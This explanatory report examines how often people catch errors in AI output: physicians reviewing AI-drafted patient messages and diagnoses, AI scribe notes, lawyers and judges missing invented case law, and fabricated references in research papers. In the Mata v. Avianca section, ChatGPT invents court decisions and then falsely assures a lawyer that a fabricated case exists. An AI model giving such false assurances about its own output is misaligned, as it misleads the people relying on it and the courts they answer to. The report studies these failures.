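BrainBench is in some ways harder than checking a model's summary. The people and the model altering the abstracts had to keep them coherent, so there should have been no contradictions to find. The experts had to use what they knew about the brain to judge which result was more likely, and a surprising but true finding could have led them to pick the wrong version. Someone checking a summary can compare it with the paper, which should catch many more errors if they take the time. BrainBench is easier in another way, because the experts knew that exactly one of the two versions was false.

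The neuroscientists were right more often when they felt confident, unlike the urologists who judged authorship. The neuroscientists seem to have had some sense of when they knew enough to judge a result.

Language models scored 81.4% on average on the human-made alterations, and the abstracts that were hard for them were mostly not the ones that were hard for the experts. A model might therefore catch false results that people miss. Luo and colleagues counted the version a model rated as more probable as its choice. This method may work less well on errors a model makes on its own, since the model may also rate those errors as probable.

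## Clinicians checking machine-drafted messages and summaries

In the United States, patients can message their doctors through a secure website called a patient portal. More than 100 health systems use generative AI to help with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. A language model drafts a reply, and the doctor edits it, discards it or sends it unchanged. Biro and colleagues (2025), in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, tested how often doctors catch mistakes in such drafts.

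### Twenty physicians and eighteen drafts

The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a study by Biro and colleagues of 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore-Washington area. Each physician worked through 18 simulated patient messages with AI-drafted replies, four of which contained planted errors. One draft misspelled a medication's name, one gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination, one missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

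Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians missed each error, according to a digest by the medical reference service epocrates. On average, they missed two thirds of the four wrong drafts. One physician corrected all four, and the other 19 each sent at least one reply that contained an error.

Seven to nine physicians sent each wrong draft unchanged. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft and still left the error in. The edit rate is therefore a poor measure of how often physicians catch mistakes.

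The child's symptoms pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. It can be fatal without prompt treatment. Vomiting and stomach pain occur in both ketoacidosis and stomach viruses, but ketoacidosis usually also causes great thirst and frequent urination. The draft gave generic advice about stomach viruses, which could be accurate in itself. Five of the 20 physicians caught the error, which required them to work out from the parent's message what was wrong with the child and then notice that the draft never mentioned it.

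Catching the misspelled drug name required only careful reading, yet physicians missed it about as often. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) also conclude from Biro's results, in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, that physicians caught omissions and objective errors at similar rates, about a quarter to a third of each. But those results cover only four errors, so one typo that was unusually hard to spot could hide a real difference.

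After the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% considered the drafts safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. These answers are understandable because the physicians had noticed little wrong, but their impressions would not have alerted the hospital to a problem.

The results don't give a false alarm rate, because an edit doesn't show that the physician suspected an error. Physicians also edit correct drafts, for example to change the tone or add a detail.

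### Checking as part of another job

OpenAI's contractors missed most of the bugs hidden in ChatGPT's code, even though they had to look for faults in order to write their critiques. In a simulated inbox, physicians only have to answer the patient. They aren't told that some of the drafts are wrong, and they can send one unread with a single click. The same is true in a clinic, so the simulation is a better guide to ordinary practice than a bug hunt.

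Biro and colleagues also suggest that automation bias was a factor, because 14 of the 18 drafts had no planted error and may have made the physicians less watchful.

Clinicians can do much better when finding errors is the whole task. For *RadMatch* (2026), four radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports that researchers had altered, without knowing how many errors each contained. They logged an average of 4.2 errors per reading on reports with five to seven injected errors. If all of these were injected errors, the radiologists caught 60% to 84% of those present. They also read 16 reports without injected errors twice each and logged three errors in the 32 readings, so they rarely raised false alarms.

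The instruction to look for errors explains only part of the difference from Biro's result, because the radiologists were also specialists reading familiar documents. The researchers meant every injected error to be clinically significant, but the radiologists graded 71% of the hallucinated findings as insignificant. A similar disagreement could have inflated the miss rate in Biro's simulation, where a physician who noticed the misspelled drug name but considered it harmless would count as having missed it.

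### Physicians who receive wrong diagnostic advice

Every physician in Biro's simulation had a draft, so the results can't show how many would have missed the child's emergency without one. Randomised trials of diagnostic advice have a comparison group, but they measure the quality of diagnoses rather than the share of errors physicians catch.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers added errors to three of the six recommendations.

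Three reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning without knowing which group each physician was in. Physicians with unaltered advice averaged 84.9%, and those with partly wrong advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with partly wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

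These averages cover all six cases, including the three where both groups had the same advice. If the groups did equally well on those three, the loss on the other three was twice the average, about 28 points for reasoning and 37 for the first-choice diagnosis. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* notes that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so the loss may have been larger still among physicians who read the wrong advice.

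All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on language models, which included how to evaluate their output critically. The course did not fully protect them from the model's errors. The trial could not show whether it helped at all, because it included no untrained physicians for comparison.

The trial also had no group that worked without AI, so some of the 14-point loss may reflect the absence of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. Other evidence suggests that bad advice does harm. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced diagnostic accuracy to significantly below baseline.

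Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) separated the two effects more directly in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, and used the AI's natural errors instead of planted ones. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant based on GPT-4o listened to all of them and suggested diagnoses, but the physicians saw its suggestions in only about half of the consultations, chosen at random.

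When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time if it was hidden. The same misleading symptoms often led physicians and the assistant to the same wrong diagnosis, so most of the agreement with wrong advice would probably have occurred anyway. Counting every match as automation bias would have greatly overstated it.

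The remaining difference of 17 points was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the experiment is too small to show whether it is real. Overall, the assistant helped physicians, who included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with it and 62.3% without it. The researchers chose difficult cases and did not let the physicians look anything up, which left more room for the assistant to help. At least one author is affiliated with the assistant's manufacturer.

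The largest drops in accuracy come from an experiment with images. Dratsch and colleagues, whose results appear in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, had 27 radiologists rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Each suggestion was a single category that a reader could adopt without following an argument, so these results may not apply to a language model's written advice.

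### Warnings and explanations

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether warnings help. They gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each score was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

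Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because they received the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, the trial can't show which of them helped. The traffic light depends on other models detecting the error. If all three models made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would encourage the physician to accept it.

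Showing physicians the model's reasoning may be less useful. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, physicians diagnosed rare blood diseases, saw a model's answer and tried again. When the answer was misleading, their second diagnosis was often the same or worse, and showing them the model's reasoning before a third attempt did not reduce the effect. The estimates are very imprecise, and an unchanged diagnosis may mean that the physician ignored the model. Physicians tended to rate the misleading answers neutrally or negatively, so they had some sense that these answers were poor.

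### Summaries compared with the full record

A summary is easier for a clinician to check than a diagnosis, because the information needed to check it is in the patient's record. Shemtob, Nouri and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, had GPT-4 and primary care doctors each summarise 70 simulated patient records. Three doctors rated each summary with the full record in front of them. They could usually tell which summaries GPT-4 had written, though nobody had told them.

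The doctors noted 11 inaccuracies across 210 ratings of GPT-4's summaries and 12 across 210 ratings of the doctors' summaries. In one case, GPT-4 wrote that a doctor had increased a patient's diabetes medication because the disease was getting worse. According to the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose, and the follow-up blood test had not yet been done.

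Because nobody had compiled a list of the errors in these summaries, eleven reports could mean that GPT-4 made few mistakes or that the doctors overlooked many. The raters were also the study's co-authors and had trained together for the task, so they may have read more carefully than a doctor between appointments. Reading a record before summarising it took a median of seven minutes, while a standard appointment with a British general practitioner lasts ten. A doctor who checked each summary against the whole record would lose most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

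*CARE* (2026) scored clinicians against a known list of errors. Three clinicians reviewed documents with and without CARE, software that flags possible omissions and hallucinated sentences in medical summaries. When they had the flags, the software pointed out 56.7% of the known omissions, and the clinicians found another 22.3%, which was about 51% of those the software had missed. Even with the flags, they removed or rewrote 56% of the hallucinated sentences and left the rest unchanged.

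Those hit rates are higher than the one third in Biro's simulation, as expected, since these clinicians knew they were looking for errors. But there were only three of them, so one careless or exceptionally careful person could have changed the figures considerably.

### Notes of the doctor's own consultations

Doctors increasingly use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note for the patient's record. The doctor who signs the note was there, so they can compare it with their memory of the conversation.

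In the pilot described in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for errors. According to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), they reported accidental omissions in 18% of the notes they checked. The physicians could report only the errors they noticed, and the notes they checked, fewer than 5% of the total, may not have been typical.

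Fox and colleagues examined 565 notes that three commercial AI scribes wrote from recorded and scripted consultations. AI models proposed possible errors, and a panel of other AI calls tried to refute each one. At least one error survived this check in 31.3% of the notes, and omissions survived in 15.4%. Two clinicians separately reviewed samples of the surviving errors and upheld 32 of 33.

Some of these errors should be obvious to the doctor who was there. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in their notes on telephone consultations. In one call, the doctor said they would normally examine the patient but could not, but the note described an examination of a rash. Because the researchers produced the notes for the study, no doctor had to sign them, so the results don't show how many doctors would have noticed the errors.

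The number of errors found also depends heavily on what the reviewer counts as an error. When Fox and colleagues replaced the panel's strict instructions with lenient ones, the share of proposed errors the panel accepted rose from 9.3% to 79.0%. They also cite a scribe manufacturer's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of AI notes, while clinicians working without help found them in 6.2%. Without a gold label, it is unclear whether the clinicians missed most of the errors or the automated reviewer counted many trivial ones.

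The review article *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition software often substitutes a similar-sounding word that makes no sense in context, which is probably easier to notice than a fluent sentence about an examination that never happened. The article also suggests that omissions are particularly hard to spot because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

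### How far the simulations apply to clinics

Biro's simulation is too small to give a precise miss rate. Fifteen of 20 physicians missed the child's emergency, but the true share among similar physicians could be from about 53% to 89%. That range accounts only for the small number of physicians. The simulation also included only four of the many mistakes a model might make, and a different four could have produced a very different result.

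Errors may also have been more common in the simulation than they are in practice. They appeared in 22% of the drafts. In a study of simulated messages from cancer patients, covered in the review by Hu and colleagues, about 7% of GPT-4's drafts were judged to pose a risk of severe harm or death. If physicians become less watchful when errors are rare, as people do in visual search, they could miss an even larger share of errors in a real inbox.

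However, doctors in real clinics use few of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that 75 healthcare professionals in New York used 19.4% of the drafts. In another clinical pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, doctors used 17.5% of the drafts, and only 2.6% of all drafts went out with little or no editing. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also reports that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit the drafts they used.

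Doctors who can ignore a draft may discard many bad ones without identifying what is wrong, which would protect patients in a way the simulation doesn't capture. But doctors' low use of drafts doesn't show that they catch the errors in the ones they keep. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in drafts add to physicians' editing. A doctor busy cutting a long reply may still overlook what it left out.

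A doctor treating a real patient might read the parent's message more carefully than Biro's physicians did, but might also have dozens of other messages to answer that day.

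## Lawyers and judges who missed invented case law

Lawyers support their arguments with earlier court decisions. A citation gives the decision's name and where to find it, so checking that the decision exists usually takes a few minutes. Language models sometimes invent decisions, complete with judges and quotations, and many lawyers and people representing themselves have cited these invented decisions in court.

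In Biro's simulation, physicians were the last people to see a message before the patient, and some sent drafts unedited. More people have a reason to check a court filing, including any second lawyer who signs it, the opposing lawyers and the judge. When one of them notices an invented case that others missed, the court often publishes an order explaining what went wrong.

### Mata v. Avianca

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca, claiming that a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight to New York. In January 2023, Avianca asked a federal court in Manhattan to dismiss the case, arguing that Mata had missed the two-year deadline in the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.*, Judge P. Kevin Castel (2023) describes in detail what Mata's lawyers did next.

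One of them, Steven Schwartz, wanted to argue that Avianca's bankruptcy had paused the deadline. He had always practised in state courts, and his firm's legal database, Fastcase, gave him only limited access to federal decisions. He turned to ChatGPT, which he had never used and took for a "super search engine".

Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy pauses the deadline, and it did so without citing any cases. He then asked for case law and specific rulings, and told it to "show me more cases". ChatGPT responded with summaries and excerpts of decisions that no court had written. All the prompts Castel quotes asked for support for Mata's side.

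Schwartz did check some of the cases, and he found two of them on Fastcase. He also searched for the full text of *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a 2019 decision by a federal appeals court, and could not find it. He relied on it anyway because he assumed ChatGPT had found it somewhere. "Maybe it's unpublished," he testified. "Maybe it was appealed." Castel notes that Schwartz may have done this search after the first filing, but he did it before giving the court what he presented as the text of the decision.

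Schwartz was not licensed to practise in that court, so Peter LoDuca, his colleague of more than 25 years, signed the filing, which was submitted on 1 March. LoDuca read it for style and grammar but did not look up any of the cases.

Avianca's lawyers looked up the cited cases and told the court on 15 March that they could not find most of them, and that the few they found did not support Mata's argument. LoDuca forwarded their filing to Schwartz without reading it, and neither withdrew the citations. The court also searched for the cases, could not find several, and in April ordered LoDuca to supply copies.

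Schwartz put together excerpts from ChatGPT, and LoDuca submitted them under oath. A careful reader would have become suspicious. *Varghese* starts as a lawsuit over one man's death and turns into a different man's lawsuit over losing his seat on an overbooked flight. Another supposed decision, *Petersen v. Iran Air*, confuses the District of Columbia with the state of Washington and cites itself as a precedent.

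Schwartz told the court about ChatGPT on 25 May, ten weeks after Avianca's lawyers had questioned the cases. He included screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist" and was in the main legal databases. His affidavit suggested that he had asked before giving the cases to the court. In June he said that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions in May, when he already suspected that the case was fake. Castel treated these shifting explanations as evidence of bad faith.

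On 22 June, Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 between them. He also ordered them to write to Mata and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision. He found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith, largely because of what they did after the warnings. He wrote that the record "would look quite different" if they had admitted the problem in March or April.

Castel attached a copy of *Varghese* to his order as an example. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis, the two leading American legal databases, initially added its full text, with links to the cases it cited. They removed the text within a few days, but until then a lawyer who searched for *Varghese* could have found what looked like confirmation that the case was real.

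### The same failures in later cases

In June 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi sanctioned all four lawyers in *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over legal fees between a Louisiana lawyer and the city. According to the ruling, both sides had cited cases that do not exist, six in total. On each side, an out-of-state lawyer wrote the filings, and the Mississippi lawyer sponsoring that colleague also signed them.

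Neither of the lawyers who wrote the filings looked up the cases. The plaintiff's lawyer, who had used a program called First Drafts, told the judge she had not known that AI could invent cases. The judge did not believe her. The city's lawyer could not claim this, because her firm's policy required its lawyers to verify the output of its research software. The judge also found that the city's lawyer knew the software was not designed to cover Mississippi law.

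Some lawyers think the software has checked the citations for them. Brinsa's *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* describes a case in which lawyers for the insurer State Farm admitted that invented authorities appeared in eight filings. The lawyer who had used the AI tool said she believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations internally, but neither was true.

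Like LoDuca, the Mississippi lawyers who co-signed the filings in the Aberdeen case missed the invented cases. One discussed the substance of the drafts with her colleague but did not check the cases. The other had got used to letting his colleague add his signature to documents he had not read. In a patent case against the retailer Overstock, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas found that all five lawyers for Lexos had broken the rules by signing filings that contained fabricated and misrepresented authority.

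Five signatures would offer strong protection if each signer checked the cases independently. If each signer caught half of the invented cases, only about 3% would get past all five. But if one person checks and the other four rely on that person, half go undetected, and if all five assume somebody else has checked, none are caught.

Opposing lawyers have the strongest motive to look for invented cases, since finding one can discredit the other side. Avianca's lawyers found the problem within two weeks. In the Aberdeen case, the judge found the invented cases while reading both sides' filings, apparently without a tip from either. The plaintiff's lawyers had already responded to a city filing that contained an invented case.

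Opposing lawyers may also respond to a mistake without recognising it. Choe-Groves describes a patent case, *Disruptive Resources, LLC v. Ballistic Barrier Products Inc*, in which a lawyer edited an AI draft by jumping from section to section and missed a page. That page proposed a definition of a patent term that his client had not been arguing for. The other side's lawyers spent time writing a reply to it. The lawyer discovered the mistake himself and reported it quickly, and the judge did not sanction him.

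Judges have missed invented cases too. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), the special master, an outside official the court appointed to handle part of the case, at first found the invented authorities persuasive, then looked them up to read more and learned that they did not exist. In other cases, the errors came to light only after the judge had ruled. In 2025 a Georgia appeals court threw out a trial judge's order in a divorce case because the order relied on cases that do not exist, and two federal judges withdrew rulings that their staff had drafted using AI.

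The problem also occurs outside the United States. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of court decisions on the subject, has a January 2026 entry for the High Court of Andhra Pradesh in India. The entry lists a judge as the person who used AI and records four invented cases.

### Lawyers who already knew the risk

Publicity about *Mata* and later cases has not stopped lawyers from filing invented citations. The city's lawyer in the Aberdeen case had attended several training courses in 2025 that covered AI. The plaintiff's lawyer apologised at a hearing on 20 January 2026. In March she filed two documents in a Louisiana bankruptcy court that cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and she again admitted that she had not checked them.

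Masnick reports in *ai hallucinations* that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, got caught citing fake cases, and that their corrected brief contained more of them.

An instruction to focus on security helped the software engineers in Braz's experiment, but they were already reviewing the code, so the instruction only had to direct their attention. It is probably harder for a general warning about AI to get a busy lawyer to start a check they might otherwise skip.

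The penalties are often small. Vaquill, a legal data vendor, counted 158 American entries in Charlotin's database in which a lawyer had to pay money. The median amount was $3,000, and the largest was $110,204, in an Oregon dispute over a family winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers in the winery dispute had cited 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations in three briefs over five months.

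In the Aberdeen case, besides imposing fines of $1,000 to $3,500, the judge removed all four lawyers from the case, barred the two who had written the filings from the court for two years, and cancelled the trial date. Both clients had to look for new lawyers.

### How many cases courts have recorded

Damien Charlotin, a French researcher who teaches legal data analysis, started the database in April 2025 because he could find little data on the problem. It listed 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*), up from 712 eleven months earlier (Bloomberg Government, 2025, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*).

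Charlotin includes a decision if the court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. He generally leaves out accusations that a court did not confirm. An entry may record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions.

The number of new cases appears to have fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462, 435 and 376 new cases in the first three quarters and 117 in about the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better models and tools.

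Some of that decline may disappear as he finds more decisions. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 entries from before 2026. The database had only 712 entries at the end of December 2025, so about a quarter of those earlier cases were still missing. If the same share of cases from the third quarter of 2026 is missing now, the real number is about 500, more than the 462 recorded so far for the first quarter.

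Court decisions also come months after the filings they concern. The lawyers in the Aberdeen case filed their invented citations in late 2025, and the judge ruled on sanctions in June 2026. An improvement in the models would therefore take time to show up in the database.

Other collections have different totals. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin's database had 1,058 American cases. UNC Law Library found 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw that carried a notice warning readers about such citations.

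### Who gets caught

When Vaquill downloaded the database on 12 October 2026, 885 of the 1,492 American entries (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers grew from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

In the British figures, people without lawyers account for a larger share. In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, Lee (2026) provisionally classified 64% of 100 entries as involving people who represented themselves and 18% as involving lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. The entries include suspected and disputed incidents. Lee warns that the percentages do not show which group makes more mistakes. That would require knowing how many filings each group wrote with AI.

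Someone without legal training may not know that a free look-up service exists, or that a chatbot can invent a case. Lawyers have fewer excuses, and the records contain more information about which of them get caught. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn analysed 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a lawyer's filing contained errors that AI had caused or probably caused.

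The 114 cases involved 129 firms and public bodies, of which 50.4% were solo practices and 39.5% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. The faulty filing came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of the cases and from the defendant's side in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved ChatGPT.

Pfefferkorn suggests that lawyers in small practices have too much work and too little support, which makes AI attractive and careful checking difficult. Schwartz's limited database subscription fits that explanation. But the figures don't show that lawyers in large firms check more carefully, because Pfefferkorn has no count of how many filings each kind of firm submitted or how many it wrote with AI. Large firms may also have more people to find and correct mistakes before a court writes about them.

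The problem also occurs with specialist products. In Vaquill's count, 117 of the American entries involving lawyers named a tool, and 30 to 40 of those named a product sold to lawyers. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that retrieve real documents before they answer.

### What the records leave out

Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* compares about 955 documented cases with roughly 40 million American court cases filed since January 2023, a rate of about one in 42,000. Charlotin told Robert that he did not think there were many cases, "all things considered".

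One in 42,000 is neither an error rate nor a miss rate, because most of those 40 million cases may have involved no AI and nobody has checked every citation in them. UNC Law Library points out that the public sees only the instances where someone was caught and the court reported it.

The records also leave out every invented case that a lawyer removed before filing. Suppose AI tools put invented cases into 10,000 drafts in a year, lawyers catch the problem in 9,500, and courts expose 400 of the remaining 500. The database would gain 400 entries, and the lawyers' hit rate would be 95%. If the tools instead put invented cases into only 2,000 drafts, lawyers caught 200, and courts exposed 400 of the other 1,800, the database would still gain 400 entries, but the lawyers' hit rate would be 10%.

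In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a January 2026 Kansas case in Charlotin's database, the court warned the plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any invented material. Charlotin ran the brief through citation-checking software he had developed, and it identified at least two hallucinations and several misrepresentations. Few filings are checked this way, so other errors may go uncounted.

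The growth in recorded cases is just as hard to interpret. More people now write filings with AI, which increases the number of errors. Opponents and judges probably also catch a larger share of those errors, because they have learned to look for invented cases and new software makes the search easier. Both trends would raise the count, and the records don't show how much each contributes.

### Not checking, and checking without success

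The hit rate for an error in a citation depends on two things:

hit rate = share of citations that someone checks × share of errors found when someone does check

Nearly everyone who looks up the citation for an invented case should notice the error. ChatGPT gave the invented case *Varghese* the citation "925 F.3d 1339", which means page 1339 of volume 925 of the Federal Reporter, third series. The decision printed there is *J.D. v. Azar*, from a different court. A reader can see that the names don't match without understanding aviation treaties or bankruptcy.

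*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free service from the Free Law Project, an American non-profit, that looks up cases by citation. Software developers can also use the project's data to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

When an invented case reaches a judge, the usual explanation is that nobody looked it up. LoDuca didn't, and neither did any of the four lawyers in the Aberdeen case, so we can learn little from their failures about how well people detect errors when they try. OpenAI's contractors did search the code and still missed most of the hidden bugs. A rule that made every lawyer look up every citation would keep nearly all invented cases out of court, but ordering the contractors to review the code would have changed nothing, because they were already reviewing it.

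Schwartz is a partial exception, because he looked for *Varghese*, failed to find it and explained the result away. His database lacked many federal decisions, so at first he had some reason to think the search had missed a real case. But Avianca's lawyers and the court then could not find the case either, and he still did not tell the court what he knew.

Real cases that a filing misdescribes are much harder to catch than invented ones, because a look-up confirms that they exist. Garner, in *Bryan Garner on Words*, calls *Mata* "the easy case" for this reason. Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a misdescribed case can also pass a quick skim, because it may come from a related area of law.

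| Error | Example | Check that should catch it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented case | *Varghese* in the Avianca lawsuit | Look up the citation |
| Invented quotation from a real case | Quotations in *Leiske v. Kidd* | Search the decision for the words |
| Real case that does not support the argument | *Perconti* in *Leiske v. Kidd* | Read the decision |
| Real case that a later court has overturned | A case cited in *Tolbert v. State* | Use a citator, a service that tracks how later courts treated a decision |

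In January 2026, the plaintiffs' lawyer in the Delaware case *Leiske v. Kidd* filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later, the defendants' lawyers reported false citations, quotations and legal claims in it. He filed a corrected brief the next day, but the errors that were harder to detect remained. According to Vice Chancellor Will (2026), the lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations himself and blamed a paralegal's review.

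The correction removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements. For example, the brief still cited a real decision, *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, for the claim that people who manage a company's affairs almost always share its financial interests. *Perconti* is about using company money for personal benefit and contains no such claim. When the defendants' lawyers objected again, the plaintiffs' lawyer insisted that the cases were real and supported his arguments.

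In November 2026, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500, Brinsa (2026) reports in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. He had chaired his firm's subcommittee on AI. According to Brinsa, the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, and the court did not sanction the firm.

Anyone could have found the error about *Perconti* by reading the decision, but that takes longer than looking up whether a case exists, and it requires some legal judgment. Lawyers often disagree in good faith about what a decision means, so a checker has to distinguish a false description from an aggressive one. Even people who check probably have a lower hit rate for misdescribed cases than for invented ones, and a higher false alarm rate.

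Charlotin's database contains mostly invented cases, which are easier to detect than errors about real cases. Of 50 entries dated 13 to 26 January 2026, 47 include at least one invented case. The other three involve only false quotations or other errors about real material. Models may have invented cases more often than they misdescribed real ones, but courts may also have overlooked more of the misdescriptions.

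When someone checked everything, the errors that are harder to detect were common. Castel found that only one of the real cases Mata's lawyers cited fully supported the point it was cited for, and another partly did. In the Aberdeen case, the judge at first identified two invented cases in one of the plaintiff's filings. One of the plaintiff's lawyers then checked every citation in all the plaintiff's filings and found misrepresentations of the law and an invented quotation across several others.

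Newer filings may contain more errors of this kind. In February 2026, a federal appeals court observed that the problem now often appears as false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). If models stop inventing cases but keep misdescribing real ones, the number of recorded incidents could fall while many errors still reach the courts.

Some of the remaining mistakes don't involve citations. Hicks cites tests by the legal AI company Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to concede, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. Looking up every case in such a brief would not reveal these mistakes. Catching them takes a lawyer who knows what the client needed to argue.

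## Fabricated references in research papers and commissioned reports

Audits of finished documents, unlike court records, start from a complete set, such as every paper from a conference, so researchers can calculate what share contains nonexistent references. Several of these audits cover machine-learning conferences, where authors and reviewers should be more aware than most people that language models invent references.

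### How many papers contain a fabricated reference

The best-known audit comes from GPTZero, a Canadian company that sells software for detecting AI-written text and fabricated references. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) describes a scan of 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The software flagged references it could not find online, and a person checked the flags. The page lists 100 fabricated references in 53 papers (51 according to another passage), or 1.1% of the papers scanned. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) reports that three to five reviewers had read each paper.

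GPTZero's staff called a reference fabricated if it had errors common in a model's output but rare in people's writing, such as a real title with invented authors. They did not count misspellings or dead links. Some of the 100 references are clearly fabricated, including two that give the author as "Firstname Lastname". The company profits from alarming results, but it published the full list, so outsiders can check it. Ansari classified all 100 references and judged 66 to be entirely invented.

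In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) independently audited a larger set of 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security between 2020 and 2025. Their software checked the title of each reference against databases and web searches, and flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen assistants then spent about a month checking these by hand and found that about 71% were real papers or non-academic sources such as websites. In 486 papers (0.86% of those audited), at least one reference could not be traced.

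Some of these papers predate ChatGPT, so they can be used to estimate how many bad references would exist without it. A reference was invalid if it was untraceable or had seriously wrong details. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025, so more than half of the 2025 figure may be ordinary human error. One security paper from before ChatGPT cites a study that does not appear in the conference proceedings named in the reference.

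The increase is much steeper at conferences on language technology. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) audited three, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. It counted a reference as fabricated if no such paper could be found or the closest match differed in at least two important details, such as title, authors, venue or page numbers. At EMNLP 2025, the most recent conference, 154 of 4,167 papers (3.7%) had at least one fabricated reference.

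| Audit | Papers examined | Papers affected | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shmatko and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025 | 4,841 | 53 | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues, eight conferences, 2020–2025 | 56,381 | 486 | 0.86% |
| Sakai and colleagues, three conferences, 2024 | 7,236 | 20 | 0.28% |
| Sakai and colleagues, three conferences, 2025 | 10,606 | 275 | 2.6% |
| Topaz's team, biomedical papers | 2,471,758 | 2,810 | 0.11% |

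The last row comes from an audit in *The Lancet* led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) gives the audit's counts. The average doesn't show that the rate rose from about 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026. Topaz told a Chinese newspaper that 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted when his team checked (*AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, 林, 2026).

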